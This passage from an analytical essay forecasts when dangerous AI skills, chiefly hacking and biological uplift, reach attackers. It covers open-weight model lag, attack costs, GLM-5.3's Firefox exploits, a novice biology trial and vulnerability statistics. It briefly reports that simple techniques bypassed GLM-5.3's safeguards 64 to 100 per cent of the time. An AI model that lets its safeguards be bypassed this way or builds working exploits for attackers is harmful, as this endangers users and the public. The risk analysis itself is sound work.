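If general progress caused most of that jump, as the Opus 5 results suggest, a forecaster who followed security purchases would have missed it too. Someone watching Anthropic's spending on coding might have expected faster progress in hacking, but probably not such a large jump.

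After a jump, forecasters have to decide whether to predict faster progress from then on. The history of electronic components suggests caution. M'Hamdi and Jeong examined three-year periods that each began with a substantial advance. On average, 79 per cent of the total improvement came in the first year, so a forecaster who assumed that year's pace would continue would usually have greatly overestimated later progress. Progress in AI may follow a different pattern, because developers can quickly spend more on whatever has just worked.

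### How a skill reaches people who couldn't have built it

Misuse usually depends on when a dangerous skill reaches an attacker, which can be much later than when it first appears. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford any given level of performance over time. The performance effect is that everyone gets a better model for the same money, so the companies that spend the most stay ahead and usually discover dangerous skills first.

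Their model treats computing power as the main thing that determines what an AI system can do, which fits the view that difficulty decides when dangerous capabilities appear. If demand decides, the first developer to find a dangerous capability could be a much smaller company that happens to build the right training tasks. The biggest developers would still be the best place to look for capabilities that arise as by-products of general training.

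A company can also release its model's weights, and then nobody else has to pay for the training. If *L* is the delay between the first model with a skill and an open-weight model that matches it, an attacker gets the skill at the earlier of two dates:

T(attacker) = min[ ln(C₀/W) / g, T(first) + *L* ]

Suppose a leading company can already pay the $100 million, so T(first) is zero. An attacker with $100,000 would wait 3.9 years to train the skill independently, but only six months if open-weight models are six months behind the leading ones. An attacker with $1,000 would also wait six months, if they can afford to run the model. The attacker's budget then has almost no effect on the date, so forecasters should focus more on what the leading developers can do and what other companies will release.

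How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of about three months for general ability in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, but about seven months for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. For hacking, Lyptus estimates a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open models trailed by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026.

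Open models can also be much cheaper to run. A simulated network attack with a limit of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Z.ai) and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that DeepSeek's model and Claude Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek's model cost 28 cents per task and Claude cost $12.50. But AISI found that DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in the network attack as a Claude model released seven months earlier, so the cheaper model is less skilled at harder tasks.

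### Did open models catch up with Mythos Preview?

In April 2026 Millidge predicted that existing open-weight models, with suitable RL, would probably match Mythos Preview's hacking ability within about a year. He didn't name a test, so whether his prediction counts as correct depends on which one we choose.

The early results were against him. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Mythos Preview had far surpassed. AISI warned that the narrowing gap did not show whether open models would repeat the spring's jump. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of a new model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed the simulated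 attack on a company network in one of 10 attempts. On ExploitBench, it produced no complete exploits in 41 tasks, while the most capable models averaged 20.

In August, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer to Mythos Preview than GLM-5.2 had. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that its ExploitBench score rose to 54.4 per cent from GLM-5.2's 24.4 per cent. On the test's 16-point scale, that is a rise from about 3.9 to about 8.7. Anthropic measured 9.9 for Mythos Preview, though the comparison is rough because the testers and tools differed.

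In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similarly capable to Mythos Preview had arrived. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in stricter rules for open models. In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

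In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Counting back from October gives March or April, around when Mythos Preview was announced. The estimate is therefore compatible with GLM-5.3 being slightly weaker than Mythos Preview or about equal to it.

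The most practical evidence comes from *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, in which Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox in the days between Mozilla publishing a fix and users receiving it. The model built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer, and succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of research. The researchers also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, without success.

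Millidge's prediction had therefore nearly come true about four months after he made it, or fully come true if we accept Fasano and colleagues' judgement. But a much simpler forecast would have done just as well. If open models trail by 4 to 7 months, an open model like Mythos Preview should have appeared between August and November 2026.

His explanation is harder to check than his date. KrASIA reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which supports his view that later training was the bottleneck and that existing models had spare capacity. However, Z.ai says it did not train GLM-5.3 as a specialised hacking model and that the skill emerged from better coding. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes Chinese companies as fine-tuning their open models to be better at cyber tasks. Without details of Z.ai's training data, it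 is plausible either that the skill was a by-product of coding or that Z.ai trained for it deliberately.

The failure against Chrome can be treated like any other failed test. Suppose an attacker has $10,000 and the cost of a successful attack falls sixfold a year. If $100,000 was not enough in October 2026, the attacker would need to wait at least 1.3 years. This estimate assumes that the cost falls smoothly, but Ament and colleagues expected the weights of a possibly stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to be released within weeks. That model could make the estimate obsolete, or it could fail as well.

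### From capability to harm

For a dangerous skill to cause harm through misuse, somebody has to want to use it, get everything else the attack requires and carry the attack out successfully. If a skill has a 90 per cent chance of existing by some date, a 10 per cent chance that anyone then attempts a major attack with it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt works, the chance of harm is 0.45 per cent. A better forecast of when the skill will arrive can change only the 90 per cent figure.

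A biology trial from the summer of 2025 shows how much can depend on the later steps. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants then attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

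With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In a statistical model fitted afterwards, its success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the other group's (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The results are compatible with a modest benefit or none, but they make a very large benefit unlikely for novices using the models of that time.

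The trial began only a few months after o3 had matched the top team of virologists on a written test. A forecaster could have predicted that result exactly and still been wrong to assume that beginners could then do expert laboratory work. A lack of hands-on knowledge had held back the Soviet and Japanese weapons programmes, and it still seems to have mattered in the trial. But the participants were beginners, so the trial is weak evidence of how much AI would help a trained biologist, and newer models could help both groups more.

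The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey distinguished between AI gaining a skill and that skill causing harm. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the top virologists. With both screening of synthetic DNA orders and strong safeguards on closed models, the estimate fell back to 0.4 per cent. AI matched the top virologists in 2025, so the experts' answers imply an annual risk of 1.5 per cent unless those protections are in place.

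Nobody can check such an estimate quickly. Several years without an epidemic of this kind would hardly help us choose between an annual risk of 1.5 per cent and one of 0.3 per cent, because the chance of five such years in a row is about 93 per cent at the higher risk and about 98.5 per cent at the lower.

Attacks on software are frequent enough to be counted. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 flaws recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

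If the share of flaws that attackers exploit holds steady, the number they exploit rises with the total. At 1.4 per cent, they would exploit 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of the 2025 total. If attackers already had all the flaws they could use, we would expect the number exploited to stay level and the share to fall. Instead, attackers seem to be using more flaws as more become known. The figures are uncertain in both directions, because some attacks go unnoticed and attackers may exploit recent flaws later.

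The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of damage, since one flaw in a widely used program can do more harm than a thousand in obscure ones. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) discusses "Black October", a name people gave to a run of critical disclosures in autumn 2026. He treats that October as when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but much of the evidence was newly disclosed flaws and reports that security teams were under strain. He also cautions that thefts from cryptocurrency firms are a weak sign of new harm, because criminals often robbed such firms before AI could help them. Axios mentions a more direct case, in which researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

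Defenders' speed also matters. GLM-5.3 needed between 12 and 48 hours for each Firefox attack, and Mozilla now releases a new version every week. At $1,000 per version, an attacker could maintain a working attack for about $52,000 a year, which a gang that demands ransoms of $500,000 could afford. But every recent attack in the experiment also depended on a second flaw that Mozilla didn't know about. Ament and colleagues reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. The next attacker will have to find another way past Firefox's protections, although a stronger model may make that easier.

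### What forecasters should watch

Forecasters rarely know in advance whether demand or difficulty will decide when a particular skill appears, so they need some indicators for each possibility.

| If the skill depends on | Watch | What this could miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Difficulty** | General benchmarks, the length of tasks that models complete, and falling costs per success | A company that trains the skill on purpose |
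| **Demand** | Purchases of training tasks, prizes, exploit prices and government contracts | Private contracts, and skills that nobody meant to buy |
| **Related commercial training** | Coding scores, and hacking tests of models without security training | Skills with no close commercial relative |

Purchases and prizes can give some warning, but the lead time varies a lot. Zerodium reported success about six weeks after its iPhone offer, while DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge took two years. An unclaimed offer suggests that the skill is still too hard at that price. Purchases of RL environments would be more informative than public prizes if outsiders could see them, but developers keep these purchases secret, and the training can be over within weeks of delivery.

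General benchmarks are the better starting point for forecasting hacking ability because they are public and frequently updated. If a model's hacking score rises much faster than its coding score, its developer is more likely to have trained it for hacking deliberately. The evidence for GLM-5.3 is less clear because KrASIA reports that it also ranked second on a test of difficult software projects, up from fifth for GLM-5.2. For biology, forecasters would learn more from newly published laboratory data and repeated trials with real participants, because models already outscore experts on question-and-answer tests.

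The plans of companies that release open weights matter whether demand or difficulty decides when dangerous capabilities appear. Z.ai first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, but by October Ament and colleagues could use it without triggering any provider's safeguards. For an attacker who can't train a model, that change in access mattered more than another year of falling training costs.
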